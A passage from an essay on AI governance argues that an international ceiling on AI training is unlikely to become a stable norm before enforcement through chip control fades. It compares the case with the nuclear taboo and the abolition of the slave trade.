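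The reward for breaching a ceiling on AI would also keep growing as algorithms improved. Enforcement against the slave trade gradually removed the people who profited from it, whereas a ceiling on AI would leave the companies, engineers and chips in place. Plan A would strengthen the incentive to breach by letting the stock of chips grow.

The largest obstacle is time, because enforcement may weaken before a norm forms. American control of the chip supply could lose most of its force in little more than a decade. The nuclear taboo took about 15 years to become established, even though deterrence and the memory of Hiroshima supported it, and AI has no comparable memory. The norm against the slave trade took 60 years. In Gan's main example, after less than two years, two countries would no longer find an AI pause worth the monitoring it requires.

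A serious AI accident could help a norm take hold sooner, as Hiroshima did, but it would have to frighten both governments and still leave them able to act. Without such an accident, a norm against exceeding a training limit is unlikely to replace inspection and the threat of a response before these weaken. The most likely exception is the norm of human command over nuclear weapons, because neither government gains much by giving up that command and both have now promised, under two American presidents, to keep it.
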